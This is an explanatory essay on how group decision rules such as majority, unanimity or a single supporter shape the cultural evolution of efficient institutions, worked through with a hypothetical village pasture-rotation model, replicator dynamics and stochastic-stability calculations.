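# How Group Decision Rules Affect the Cultural Evolution of Efficient Institutions

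## Rules as group strategies, and how populations get stuck with bad ones

Villages that share a pasture need a rule about who may graze animals on it and when. In a hypothetical valley with many such villages, each has twenty households and uses one of two rules. Under open grazing, households graze their animals wherever there is grass. Under rotation, the village closes half of the pasture each season so that the grass can recover, and the households fine anyone whose animals stray into the closed half. Rotation feeds more animals and would make every household better off. Some villages use it, while others have grazed openly for as long as anyone can remember. Researchers who study such cases ask why the open-grazing villages do not switch, and whether the way they make decisions is part of the reason.

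The field of cultural evolution treats culture as a kind of inheritance. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a system that carries information between people and down the generations through social learning. As in biology, culture has variation (people come up with different rules), inheritance (others learn them) and selection (some rules spread at the expense of others). Social scientists usually call such rules institutions.

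Much of the theory turns on whom people copy. Payoff-biased learning means copying people or groups more often when they seem to do better. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, use a common formula for it. Person A compares payoffs with another person, B, and takes up B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(s(πA − πB)))

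where πA and πB are the two payoffs and s sets how strongly payoffs sway the choice. At s = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At s = 1, somebody who earns 3 and looks at somebody who earns 5 switches with probability 0.88, and the better-off person copies the worse-off one with probability 0.12. Mistakes happen, only less often than improvements.

Conformist learners instead copy common choices disproportionately often. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) illustrates this with tourists choosing among five restaurants. The chance of picking a restaurant is proportional to (n + 1)^α, where n is the number of guests already there. With α = 1, the most popular restaurant changes over the evening. With α above 1, one restaurant can become much more popular than the rest, even though nothing in the model makes its food better. The same formula can be applied to a herder whose neighbours are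 14 households that favour open grazing and 4 that favour rotation. The herder sides with open grazing with probability 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.9 at α = 2.

In the pasture case, people copy preferences about rules, but the village as a whole follows one rule. Most households may well prefer rotation while open grazing stays in force. The procedure that turns preferences into the rule in force is the aggregation rule. It might be a show of hands, a headman's decision, discussion until nobody objects, or households informally watching each other and adjusting.

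Most evolutionary models of cooperation follow individuals who interact in given ways and leave out how a group agrees on a rule, as Gavrilets and Currie (2023) point out in *Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions*. Even models of cultural transmission tend to skip this step. Currie and colleagues include it by using an approach from economics, in which members play a "political game" that settles the rule and then an "economic game" whose payoffs depend on it. In their simulation, members vote on a fine for people who do not contribute to a common pot. The simulation starts with no fine and only 5% contributors, and contributors end up in the majority. It is an illustration with fairly generous assumptions, since the free-riders correctly forecast that they will gain from the fine in the long run and so vote for it.

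### Two conventions, one of them better

A small game shows why a village may keep its current rule. Each entry in the table below is a household's payoff from dealing with one neighbour, whose payoffs follow the same table.

| | Neighbour rotates | Neighbour grazes openly |
|---|---|---|
| Household rotates | 5 | 0 |
| Household grazes openly | 4 | 3 |

A household gets 0 if it keeps off the closed half while its neighbour's animals eat the grass there. The payoff of 4 already includes the fine. Without a fine, slipping animals into the closed half might yield 6, more than the 5 from keeping to the rule, and rotation would break down. As an example of how real communities enforce their rules, Currie and colleagues describe Nepalese irrigation villages that put a rule-breaker's cow in a pen in the middle of the village, where anybody may milk it until the owner pays.

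With the fine in place, both rules are conventions, because each household does best to follow either one as long as enough others do. A household that stops rotating while all the others rotate drops from 5 to 4, and one that starts rotating while all the others graze openly drops from 3 to 0. Rotation is the efficient rule because it gives the highest total payoff (10 for a pair of households, against 6), and since the households gain equally, it is also better for each of them. However, open grazing is the risk-dominant convention, meaning the better choice for a household that thinks its neighbour is equally likely to do either, since it then yields 3.5 on average and rotation yields 2.5.

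The difference is easier to see in a village of twenty households, where each deals equally often with the other nineteen. Rotating pays better only if more than three quarters of the others rotate, which means at least fifteen. Starting from open grazing, fifteen households must therefore switch at a loss before a sixteenth gains by switching, whereas five departures from rotation are enough to make a sixth worthwhile. Chance switches will move a village into open grazing much more easily than out of it, and a village can stay in open grazing for a very long time.

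Attitudes to risk also affect which convention a population settles on. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses two-action games in which players usually, but not always, choose their best reply. More risk-seeking players favour the convention with the higher payoff, while more risk-averse players favour the one with the better worst case. In the pasture game, the cautious choice is open grazing, which always yields at least 3. Households that could not survive one bad season may have good reason to choose it.

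If the village votes by simple majority and everybody abides by the result, eleven of the twenty households are enough to adopt rotation. All the households then switch together, so nobody has to rotate alone, and each household goes from 3 to 5 at once. The number of members who must favour a new rule before the group adopts it is called the quota. It is eleven for this vote and would be twenty if the village required unanimity. If a headman decides alone, the change depends only on whether he favours it.

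### Why rules may improve more slowly than tools

A herder with an idea for a better knife can make one and test it, but nobody can test rotation alone. Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that research on cultural evolution has concentrated on individual traits, whereas many of the properties that give one group an advantage over another exist only in how the group is organised, with different people in different roles. Rotation is such a property because it needs people to set the dates, watch the closed half and collect the fines. A herder who understands the rule and wants it still cannot practise it without the others. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, call practices that make sense only in relation to the welfare of the whole group "policies", and observe that one person can rarely change them.

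In *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024) build a more general argument on this contrast. Tools can improve quickly even when their makers understand little. In one experiment they review, successive participants adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels got steadily faster, although the participants' understanding of the physics stayed poor. They only needed to see which wheel was fastest and start from there.

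The payoff from following a rule depends on how many others follow it, so a good rule that few people follow can look like a bad one. In the pasture game, for example, rotating is the best rule available, but a household that rotates alone gets 0, the worst result in the table. People also have fewer rules to choose from than tools, because a person can make a new tool alone, but a new rule needs a group to coordinate on it. They can often see alternative rules only by looking at other groups.

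This limits payoff-biased learning within a village. Under open grazing, households that would prefer rotation earn the same as those that would not, because they all live under the same rule. Comparing their earnings therefore reveals nothing about which rule is better. A useful comparison requires a nearby village that practices rotation, and whether one exists depends on what earlier villages decided.

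Even then, the results are hard to judge. Molho and colleagues note that a rule's effects usually take longer to appear than a tool's, that people with different interests may judge the same rule differently, and that a group without a clear signal may have to deliberate until most members are convinced. They cite laboratory work in which solutions improved clearly over time when participants could easily evaluate them, but only weakly when they could not. Uncertain people also copy others more, which helps preserve whatever tradition is in place.

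All of this is an argument from a review, for which Molho and colleagues collected no data. They propose testing the comparison with transmission chains, which are experiments where each set of participants passes its solution on to the next. So far, researchers have mostly used these chains to study tools.

An earlier experiment that Baum and Richerson describe suggests that the handicap depends on circumstances. Groups of four chose by consensus between red anagrams, which paid each member 10 cents at once, and blue anagrams, which paid 25 cents but imposed a wait before the next one. Every twelve minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, and the others instructed the newcomer. Over the generations, groups came to choose blue when the wait was one minute and blue paid better, and red when the wait was three minutes and red paid better. At two minutes the colours paid equally,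 and the groups settled on red, the immediate reward. Having to decide as a group did not by itself prevent improvement, but the better option was very easy to judge because members had the same interests and saw their money within minutes.

### How a convention changes

Molho and colleagues describe the replacement of one convention by another in three phases, which scholars have likened to the biologist Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory of evolution. First, some members of a group depart from the old convention against their immediate interest, until there are enough of them to reach a tipping point. The rest of the group then adopts the new convention out of self-interest. Finally, the new convention spreads to other groups, because they copy a successful neighbour, because people migrate to the successful group, or because that group wins a conflict. Models of cultural group selection,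 the spread of traits through the success of the groups that have them, deal mostly with this third phase.

In *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) stress that being among the first to abandon a norm often leaves people worse off, even when they share reasons to change. In the laboratory game in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (2015), a player who keeps to the old norm gets 100 points, while a player who moves to the new one alone gets 20. The group's norm changes only if the number of movers reaches a threshold, which the experimenters varied. Molho and colleagues summarise another experiment in which participants could set the penalties for failing to coordinate, and tended to set them so high that they hindered beneficial change.

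An aggregation rule can replace departures made at a loss with stated preferences. Without a procedure, our village needs fifteen households to rotate at a loss, whereas a majority vote needs only eleven raised hands. Unanimity requires twenty hands, more than the fifteen departures, but a household loses far less by raising a hand than by giving up a season's grass.

A binding decision can move everyone to the new convention at once, but only if people comply. Suppose the vote is eleven to nine and the nine go on grazing as before. Each of the eleven then finds that only ten of the other nineteen households rotate, well short of the fifteen needed to make rotating worthwhile, and does better by giving up. The new rule holds by itself only if at least sixteen households keep to it, so a vote can pass and the old rule can still remain in force.

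Whether the aggregation rule affects the spread of a new rule between villages depends on how the new rule spreads. A village that wants to copy its neighbour must approve the new rule through its own procedure, and a demanding procedure can delay a rule that already works well next door. But migrants join a village where the rule is already in force, and a conqueror may impose one without the villagers' approval.

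### Untried, unrecognised or blocked

*Understanding sustainable cooperation* (2025), a review, reports that inefficient institutions can last a long time even when better ones are available, and that they rarely change from within. This persistence has at least three causes, and a village's decision procedure does not affect them all in the same way.

A population may keep a bad rule because nobody has tried the better one. Payoff-biased learning can only spread what somebody is already doing. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, show this with a task in which participants fed nutrients to virtual plants and passed advice to the next generation. When all plants were grey, solutions improved over four generations. When the plants had colours, scores did not improve significantly, and many participants matched nutrients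 to colours, a strategy that cost about five times as much as the best solution and did not increase the yield. Participants in the colour condition were no worse at choosing whom to learn from, picking the highest scorer of the previous generation 78% of the time, against 72% in the grey condition. But they explored less, and only 52% of their solutions were unique, compared with 78%. Participants worked individually, so this is indirect evidence about group rules, where trying something new is even harder.

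A group may also have tried the better rule and failed to see that it was better. A village might introduce rotation in a drought year, lose animals, and blame the loss on closing half the pasture. Noisy or delayed results make such errors likely. In an earlier version of the plant experiment, participants could not see scores when they chose whom to learn from, and Saral and colleagues found no significant improvement even with grey plants. A rule that worked in one village may also work less well in another that lacks something it relied on, such as a trusted person to collect fines. The second village may then be right to drop it.

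The remaining possibility is that members recognise the better rule but something stops them from adopting it. Even when everyone would gain equally, as in the pasture game, the first to switch may be worse off, or the quota may be so high that a few doubters can block the change. When the gains are unequal, the people who profit from the old rule may also control how the group decides. Currie and colleagues cite the institutions that Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up in Latin America, which favoured the colonists and hindered economic performance in the longer run. People who benefit from such a rule are unlikely to support one that would produce more in total unless they get a share of the gains.

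Counting preferences helps to tell these situations apart. If most households in an open-grazing village favour rotation but open grazing is still in force, something is blocking the change, and a different aggregation rule might allow it. If most households favour open grazing, lowering the quota to a simple majority will not bring in rotation. The neighbours' decision procedures can still matter to such a village, because villages that change their rules with little support try more rules, including bad ones, which gives the rest of the valley more to compare.

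## How the aggregation rule sets the pace of learning

A vote can move a whole village to rotation at once, but only after enough households prefer it, and preferences spread by copying. The aggregation rule also affects the copying, because it determines how often people who prefer the better rule live under it. A small model built from standard parts can illustrate this. As Jansson notes about models in general, it can show that some assumptions are sufficient to produce a result, but not that they cause it in any real population.

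Suppose herders in a large valley form new camps of n members at random each season. Each camp follows one rule for the season, either A (open grazing) or B (rotation). A fraction p of all herders prefer B. When a camp follows B, everyone complies and earns b more than under A, including those who opposed B. In the pasture game, b would be 2, the difference between 5 and 3. After the season, each herder compares earnings with someone from anywhere in the valley and may adopt that person's preference. *Replicator population dynamics of group (n-agent) interactions* (2019) uses the same arrangement for a different game, with people earning from their own group and imitating people from any group.

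The closest published equivalent comes from economics. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) analyse a group of n people who each decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit, which the group receives only if at least k contribute. If "contribute" is replaced with "prefer B", this is a camp with a quota of k. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) study a wide class of such games in a large population that forms groups at random and learns from payoffs. Both papers are about contributing rather than choosing rules, but the mathematics carries over.

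### The response curve

The response curve, G(p), is the probability that a camp adopts B when a fraction p of the population prefers it. With a quota of k, it is the probability that a random camp contains at least k supporters:

G(p) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula for the chance that a committee accepts a project. Procedures without a quota also have response curves. For example, if a camp draws lots and the winner decides, G(p) = p.

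The table shows the share of camps that follow B when n = 5.

| How the camp decides | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.99999 |
| A random member decides | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Majority (three of five) | 0.0086 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Unanimity | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Majority rule amplifies whichever preference is more common. When one herder in ten prefers B, fewer than one camp in a hundred follows it. Once nine in ten prefer B, about 99 camps in a hundred do.

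### Why only pivotal supporters gain

B can spread by payoff-biased learning only if the herders who prefer it earn more on average than those who do not. Both kinds of herder earn b whenever their camp follows B, so any difference in their average earnings can only come from how often each kind is in such a camp.

A supporter of B lives under B if at least k − 1 of the other n − 1 members also support it. An opponent needs at least k of them. Their prospects therefore differ in one situation only, when exactly k − 1 of the others support B, because then the herder's own preference decides the matter. The chance of that is the pivotal probability:

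π(p) = C(n − 1, k − 1) p^(k − 1) (1 − p)^(n − k)

For example, in a group of five under majority rule with p = 0.1, a supporter lives under B with probability 0.0523 and an opponent with probability 0.0037. The difference, 0.0486, is π(0.1).

On average, then, supporters earn b·π(p) more than opponents. Copying can change p only when one person in the comparison prefers A and the other prefers B, which happens in proportion to p(1 − p). If s is the strength of learning, this gives

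dp/dt = s · b · p(1 − p) · π(p)

This is the replicator equation, the standard description of how a strategy spreads when people copy success. The copying formula that Wang and colleagues use leads to the same equation, with tanh(s·b/2) in place of s·b. (They also study payoffs that deliberately reward pivotal opinions, whereas here only pivotal herders gain an advantage simply because everybody shares the benefit.)

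The slope of the response curve G is nπ(p), the group size times the pivotal probability. If p rises slightly, each of the n members becomes slightly more likely to be a supporter, and an extra supporter changes the camp's decision with probability π(p). Sah and Stiglitz derive this slope for committees, and it also follows from a general rule that Peña and colleagues use to differentiate sums like G. When herders copy individuals, the pace of learning therefore depends on the steepness of the response curve, not its height.

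The response curve rises from 0, when nobody wants B, to 1, when everybody does. Its average slope is therefore 1, and the average of π over all values of p is 1/n, whatever the quota. For a camp of five, that average is 0.2. Changing the quota can make supporters more likely to be pivotal early, midway or late, but it makes them less likely to be pivotal at other stages.

### Camps of five

The table gives the pivotal probability in camps of five. Since p(1 − p) is the same for every procedure in a column, the numbers in a column also give the relative speeds at which B gains supporters.

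| How the camp decides | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.0001 |
| A random member decides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Majority | 0.049 | 0.375 | 0.049 |
| Unanimity | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.656 |

At p = 0.1, support grows about 13 times as fast when one supporter is enough as under majority rule, and about 6,600 times as fast as under unanimity. At p = 0.5, majority rule is the fastest of the four rules. At p = 0.9, unanimity is by far the fastest and a quota of one is the slowest. The rows for one supporter and for unanimity mirror each other because, when one supporter is enough to adopt B, keeping A requires unanimity. Majority rule is faster than a random decider only when p is between about 0.24 and 0.76.

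Slow growth in support matters less if most camps already follow B. When one supporter is enough, learning nearly stops once p is high, because most of the remaining opponents already benefit from B and have nothing to gain by changing their minds. But at p = 0.5, 97% of camps already follow B. A more useful measure is therefore the time until 90% of camps follow B. Starting from p = 0.1 and measuring time in units of 1/(s·b), the equation gives 4.8 if one supporter is enough, 19 under majority rule, 22 with a random decider and about 2,900 under unanimity. Majority rule starts slowly but gets there slightly sooner than the random decider, because it needs only 75% support, while the random decider needs 90%.

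Under unanimity, however, almost all of the 2,900 units of time pass while support is still low, and in a real valley other events would probably decide the outcome first.

### When it costs something to prefer the better rule

So far, holding a preference has been free. In practice, a herder who speaks up for rotation may spend evenings arguing about it or annoy a neighbour with a large herd. Suppose that supporting B costs a herder c, whether or not the camp adopts it. Support then grows only where

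b·π(p) > c

When the cost c is a twentieth of the benefit b, support for B grows only if the pivotal probability exceeds 0.05. Under majority rule, that probability is 0.049 at p = 0.1. Support therefore dies out if it starts below about p = 0.10, even though the cost is small and everyone would be better off under B. Above that point, support grows until p reaches about 0.90, beyond which supporters are again pivotal too rarely for the expected benefit to exceed the cost. By then, 99% of camps follow B.

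With a random decider, each member is pivotal with probability 0.2 at every level of support. B therefore spreads from any starting point until everyone prefers it, and would do so at any cost below 0.2b.

When one supporter is enough, B also spreads from any starting point but stops at about p = 0.53, with 98% of camps following it. The other 47% of herders let others argue for it. Under unanimity, B dies out if it starts below about p = 0.47 and takes over completely if it starts above that. Peña and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally in games where contributors always bear a cost. If one contributor is enough, the population settles at a stable mixture. If everyone has to contribute, the population ends up with all or none contributing, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. For quotas in between, contributors disappear from any starting point if the cost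 is too high (above 0.375b for majority rule in camps of five). Otherwise, the population either settles at a mixture or loses its contributors, depending on where it starts.

*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) examines a related problem with explicit voting. People in randomly formed groups contribute to a common pot, vote on how to share it, and learn from the results. A private cost of taking part narrows the scope for cooperation in a similar way under two methods of counting votes. This suggests that the cost matters more than the details of the count, at least for similar voting rules. The difference between majority and unanimity is much larger.

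High quotas can have the opposite effect on motivation when most people already agree. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* considers members whose private payoffs depend on their own votes. Under majority rule, their votes are often not pivotal, so they can follow the private payoff and leave the decision to others. Unanimity reduces this free-riding. The same logic applies to the right-hand column of the table. With 90% support, a supporter is pivotal 13 times as often under unanimity as under majority rule.

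### Copying the rule instead of the person

In the model, if three members of a camp vote for a rule and two vote against it because they prefer A, all five share equally in the prosperity the rule brings. A visitor who admires the camp and copies the preference of a random member therefore has a two-in-five chance of copying the preference for A, although A did not contribute to the camp's success.

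Visitors could instead ask which rule the camp follows. Currie and colleagues suggest that countries which are doing well economically are more likely to have their institutions copied, and such copying concerns the rule in force and not the opinions of individual citizens. To represent this, let a herder who prefers A look at a random camp elsewhere. If that camp follows B, the herder sees that B pays b more and switches at a rate of s·b. Nobody switches back, because camps under A do worse. Then

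dp/dt = s · b · (1 − p) · G(p)

Growth now depends on the height of the response curve, which determines how many camps there are to learn from. At p = 0.1 the heights are 0.41 (one supporter), 0.10 (random member), 0.0086 (majority) and 0.00001 (unanimity). The order is the same as before, but the gaps are wider. Compared with when herders copied individuals, support at p = 0.1 grows about six times as fast when one supporter is enough, five times as fast with a random decider, and 1.8 times as fast under majority rule. Growth is unchanged under unanimity, because everybody in a camp that follows B also prefers B, so a visitor learns the same thing from the members as from the rule the camp follows.

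The late slowdown under low quotas also disappears, because the speed of learning now depends on the height of G, which never falls as support grows, rather than on its slope, which can fall to almost nothing. At p = 0.5 the procedure with a quota of one is the fastest (0.97, against 0.50 for majority and for the random decider and 0.03 for unanimity), whereas it was tied for slowest when herders copied individuals. At p = 0.9 the heights all lie between 0.59 and 1, so the choice of procedure hardly matters. A small private cost of 0.05b for supporting B also no longer stops B from spreading, provided that herders look only at how camps are doing, because the difference between camps is about b.

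Real people probably do some of both. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates a population whose groups manage local resources, and separates selection between groups from selection between individuals. The rules that became dominant matched those that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well. Selection between groups drove the spread of rules that concern the whole group, while selection between individuals stayed relatively weak, as one would expect where members share most of a rule's benefit. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* extends the copying model behind the replicator equation to a population divided into groups, and finds that norms that benefit a group can spread fast under plausible conditions.

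People may also learn without copying anyone. In *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014), players compare their payoff with the one they had hoped for instead of with another player's. In a game where a shared good requires a minimum number of contributors, this kind of learning promotes cooperation better than imitation does when the minimum is close to the size of the group, while imitation can be better when the minimum is small. So a high quota is a handicap partly because people learn by imitation, which depends on someone else having already succeeded.

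### Trying rules and screening them

The results so far favour low quotas, at least early on, because B was better by assumption. But a quota of one lets any member introduce a rule that ruins the pasture as easily as one that introduces rotation. If 10% of herders prefer the harmful rule, 41% of camps adopt it under a quota of one, compared with fewer than 1% under majority rule.

Sah and Stiglitz study this trade-off for committees whose members want the same thing but make mistakes. Members approve a good project with one probability and a bad project with a lower one. Raising the quota reduces the number of bad projects the committee accepts and also the number of good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five members approves 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones:

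| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Sah and Stiglitz prove that simple majority is best when members are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and a randomly chosen project would break even. A lower quota is better when most proposals are good, and a higher one is better when most are bad. In the example, if good and bad proposals have effects of equal size, the best quota is two when nine proposals in ten are good and four when nine in ten are bad. Similarly, they argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation accepts more bad projects when any one unit can approve them, and rejects more good ones when approval has to pass up through a hierarchy.

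These models treat a decision as final, but herders can learn from a bad season. If a harmful rule reduces each member's payoff by h while it is in force, the equation for people who copy individuals is the same as before with −h in place of b, so the pivotal probability also sets how quickly herders stop supporting the rule. When one supporter is enough to adopt it, they try it often and turn against it quickly. Under unanimity they almost never try it, so almost nobody finds out that it is harmful, and support takes about 40,000 times as long to fall from 10% to 5% as it does when one supporter is enough.

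This makes fast trial cheaper than the figure of 41% suggests. The table adds up the average herder's losses over the whole process, starting from 10% support, with s set to 1. (The sizes of b and h cancel out, because herders learn about a large difference faster in exact proportion.)

| How the camp decides | Loss from a harmful rule until support for it dies out | Benefit missed while a better rule spreads |
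|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 0.59 | 2.3 |
| A random member decides | 0.53 | 11.5 |
| Majority | 0.18 | 15.1 |
| Unanimity | 0.11 | 2,900 |

A quota of one initially puts a harmful rule in force in 48 times as many camps as majority rule does, but the total loss is only about three times as large. Majority rule loses far more by being slow to adopt a better rule. On these numbers, harmful proposals would have to outnumber good ones by about thirty to one for majority rule to do better overall.

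That ratio should not be taken as an estimate for any real society, because it depends on herders seeing the results correctly within a season, on camps being able to drop a rule freely, and on the damage being temporary. If a bad rule strips the soil for a generation, how often camps try it matters most, and the careful procedures look much better. The comparison suggests that a high quota is justified mainly by harm that is irreversible or hard to notice, and that screening out a bad rule in advance is worth less where camps can easily recognise and repeal it.

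Trying and screening also affect what members learn. Piezunka, Aggarwal and Posen (2022), in *The Aggregation–Learning Trade-off*, point out that people in an organisation get feedback on what the organisation chose, not on what they would have chosen themselves. They find that decision structures that combine members' knowledge well can be bad at helping members learn. A procedure that rarely makes mistakes may give members little experience of the alternatives.

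The model also assumes that herders express the same preference under every procedure. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* (Piezunka and Schilke, 2023) argues that a decision structure affects how members vote as well as how their votes are counted, and that the two effects work against each other. A lower quota lets a proposal pass with fewer votes, but it can also make members less willing to vote for it. If so, the real differences between quotas are smaller than those in the tables.

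### Larger camps, lasting camps and unequal gains

In larger camps, each member is less likely to be pivotal. At p = 0.1, increasing the camp from five members to 21 lowers the pivotal probability from 0.049 to about 0.000006 under majority rule, from 0.2 to 0.048 under a random decider, and from 0.656 to 0.12 with a quota of one. With a private cost of 0.05b, the starting share below which B dies out under majority rule therefore rises from 0.10 to about 0.33. Under a random decider, B dies out from any starting point in the larger camp, because a one-in-21 chance of deciding no longer covers the cost.

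Nöldeke and Peña prove a general result of this kind for a fixed quota above one. As the group grows, both the expected payoff and the chance of success fall in the best outcome the group can reach when all its members behave alike. In their example, where the quota is six and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 can succeed, and in larger groups nobody contributes. If the quota grows in proportion to the group, as it does under majority rule, nobody contributes once the group exceeds a certain size, however small the cost.

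Camp size has a different effect when herders copy the rule in force. With a quota of one, larger camps are more likely to contain at least one supporter, so at p = 0.1 the share of camps following B rises from 41% with five members to 89% with 21. Under majority rule, the share falls from 0.86% to about 0.0001% over the same range. A large camp with a low quota also adopts more bad rules. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best quota rises with committee size, though by less than the number of members added.

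Most villages, unlike the camps, keep the same members for years, so herders cannot compare rules by looking at their neighbours' earnings. *The dynamics of strategic voting* (2024) deals with a similar difficulty, because voters of the same party receive the same payoff however they vote. In that paper, voters copy a neighbour whose vote would have served them better than their own. They must therefore work out what would have happened, which is easier for a vote between two known parties than for a grazing rule nobody has tried.

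Whether groups last also affects how often they try something new. Suppose one member of a lasting camp of five prefers B and nobody changes their mind. Under majority rule, the camp votes four to one against B every season. If the camp draws lots each season instead, B comes into force once every five seasons on average, and all five members experience it. In *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, each animal learns from the outcome its group experienced, not the one it preferred. If people learn the same way, a single trial of B can persuade the four opponents. Lasting groups also make the binomial formula for G(p) inaccurate, because supporters may cluster in some villages and meet a quota there that the same number of people spread evenly would miss.

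The people who decide may also differ from the people who benefit. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* models people who adopt a costly system of punishment either by a group vote or by moving to a group that has one. Voting and learning can establish such a system, but it is seriously threatened when the decision-making unit does not match the scale of the public good, because some people can then benefit without contributing. In the valley, if part of the gain from one camp's rotation went to its neighbours, supporters' earnings advantage over opponents would be smaller than b·π(p), and even a small private cost could stop B from spreading.

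Finally, members may not gain equally. Suppose one herder in five has a large herd and gains 10 from a new rule, everyone else loses 1, and all of them know their own interests. In a random camp of five, the rule is efficient if at least one member has a large herd, since that member's gain of 10 exceeds the other four members' combined loss of 4. Under a quota of one, these are exactly the camps that adopt the rule, and they make up 67% of all camps. Under majority rule, only 6% of camps adopt it. But if the owner of a large herd gains only 2, the rule makes a camp with one such owner worse off in total, and the camp still adopts it under a quota of one. Such camps make up 41% of the valley. A quota of two would then be ideal, since the rule is efficient exactly when at least two members gain from it.

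Copying successful people also becomes less reliable. A herder with three goats who adopts the opinions of the richest person in the valley may support a rule that benefits only people with large herds.

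## Change without a group decision: individuals and small coalitions

In many villages, no vote or headman sets the grazing rule, so the rule is whatever most households do. Such a village can still change its rule, but only through households acting separately or in small groups.

### Waiting for enough mistakes

In the early 1990s, economists developed a method for analysing how a population drifts between conventions. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, credit it to Foster and Young (1990), Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993). The village of twenty households can illustrate the method step by step. Each household deals with all the others, and is better off rotating only if more than three quarters of the others rotate.

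Each season, every household makes its best reply to last season's behaviour, meaning the choice that would have given it the best result. It grazes openly if all the others did, and it rotates if all the others rotated. If households always followed this rule, the village would keep its first convention forever. Suppose instead that each household, with a small probability ε, does the opposite of its best reply, because it misjudges the situation or wants to try something. Usually only one or two households do this, and they return to the convention the next season. Occasionally, enough households do it in the same season to change the best reply for everyone.

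From open grazing, this takes sixteen households in the same season. Fifteen are just too few, because each of the fifteen sees only fourteen others rotating and goes back. From rotation, it takes five. The average wait is roughly one divided by the chance that so many households err at once:

| Chance of an error (ε) | Seasons until the village leaves rotation | Seasons until the village leaves open grazing |
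|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 3 trillion |
| 1% | 730,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Both waits grow as errors become rarer, but the second grows far faster because it depends on ε to the power of sixteen instead of five. With very rare errors, the village would therefore spend almost all of its history under open grazing, whichever rule it started with, which makes open grazing the stochastically stable convention. In two-action games like this one, where everybody deals with everybody, the stochastically stable convention is the risk-dominant one, which here is the inefficient rule.

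One reason to be careful with this result is that the long run can take a very long time to arrive. At an error rate of 1%, a village that starts with rotation keeps it for hundreds of thousands of seasons, so its starting point explains its practice far better than the theory's long-run prediction does. Newton and Angus call it a pervasive criticism of the whole approach that these waits are so long.

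The prediction also depends on who makes errors. Newton and Angus cite a proof by Bergin and Lipman that suitable error rates can make any of the stable conventions the long-run winner. For instance, people who are doing badly may experiment more than people who are doing well. If households in an open-grazing village err with probability ε and those in a rotating village with probability ε⁴, the probability of leaving rotation is of order ε²⁰ and that of leaving open grazing is of order ε¹⁶, so rotation wins in the long run. The assumption is extreme (at ε = 0.1, households in the rotating village err a thousand times less often), but it shows that predictions based on counting errors also need a good theory of why people make them.

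### Dealing with neighbours only

The waits are so long partly because each household deals with the whole village, so a few pioneers make up only a small part of anyone's dealings. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) finds that history largely determines what people do in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, but that error and adjustment may decide the outcome within a realistic time when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

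Suppose that better grass raises the payoff from mutual rotation from 5 to 8, while straying onto a rotating neighbour's closed half still yields 4. A household then does better by rotating whenever more than three sevenths of its neighbours rotate, so rotation is both efficient and risk-dominant. But if all twenty households deal with each other, nine must still start rotating by mistake in the same season, which takes about 17,000 seasons at an error rate of 10%.

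If instead the households live around a lake and each deals only with its two immediate neighbours, two adjacent pioneers are enough. Half of each pioneer's neighbours rotate, which is more than the three sevenths required, and the same is true for the next household on either side. The group of rotating households therefore grows by one at each end every season. Two adjacent households err together about once in six seasons, and rotation then takes about nine more seasons to spread round the lake, so the whole change takes about 15 seasons.

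However, local dealings help whichever convention is risk-dominant, and with the original payoffs that is open grazing. If two adjacent households around the lake stopped rotating, open grazing would spread from them in the same way. A village that had reached rotation would begin to lose it after about six seasons, compared with 23 when everybody deals with everybody.

### When nobody is organised

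Belloc and Bowles (2012), in *The persistence of inferior cultural-institutional conventions*, write that inferior conventions persist "because nobody is organized", and people who act one by one do best to conform. Elites play no part in this explanation, whereas economists often explain bad institutions by the power of those who profit from them.

Belloc and Bowles model two classes, such as workers, who choose a norm, and employers, who choose a contract. As a stylised example, they compare Volkswagen, where joint management is paired with a cooperative workforce, and Fiat, where top-down management is paired with an oppositional one. The Volkswagen pairing is better for both sides. But Fiat's owners would do even worse if they offered joint management to hostile workers, and its workers would gain nothing by cooperating with top-down managers.

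A member departs from the best reply with probability

σ = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

where Δ is what the departure costs and β is how closely people maximise their payoffs. The wait for a change is approximately one divided by the probability that exactly the necessary number, m, out of the z members of a class depart in the same period:

waiting time ≈ 1 / [C(z, m) σ^m (1 − σ)^(z − m)]

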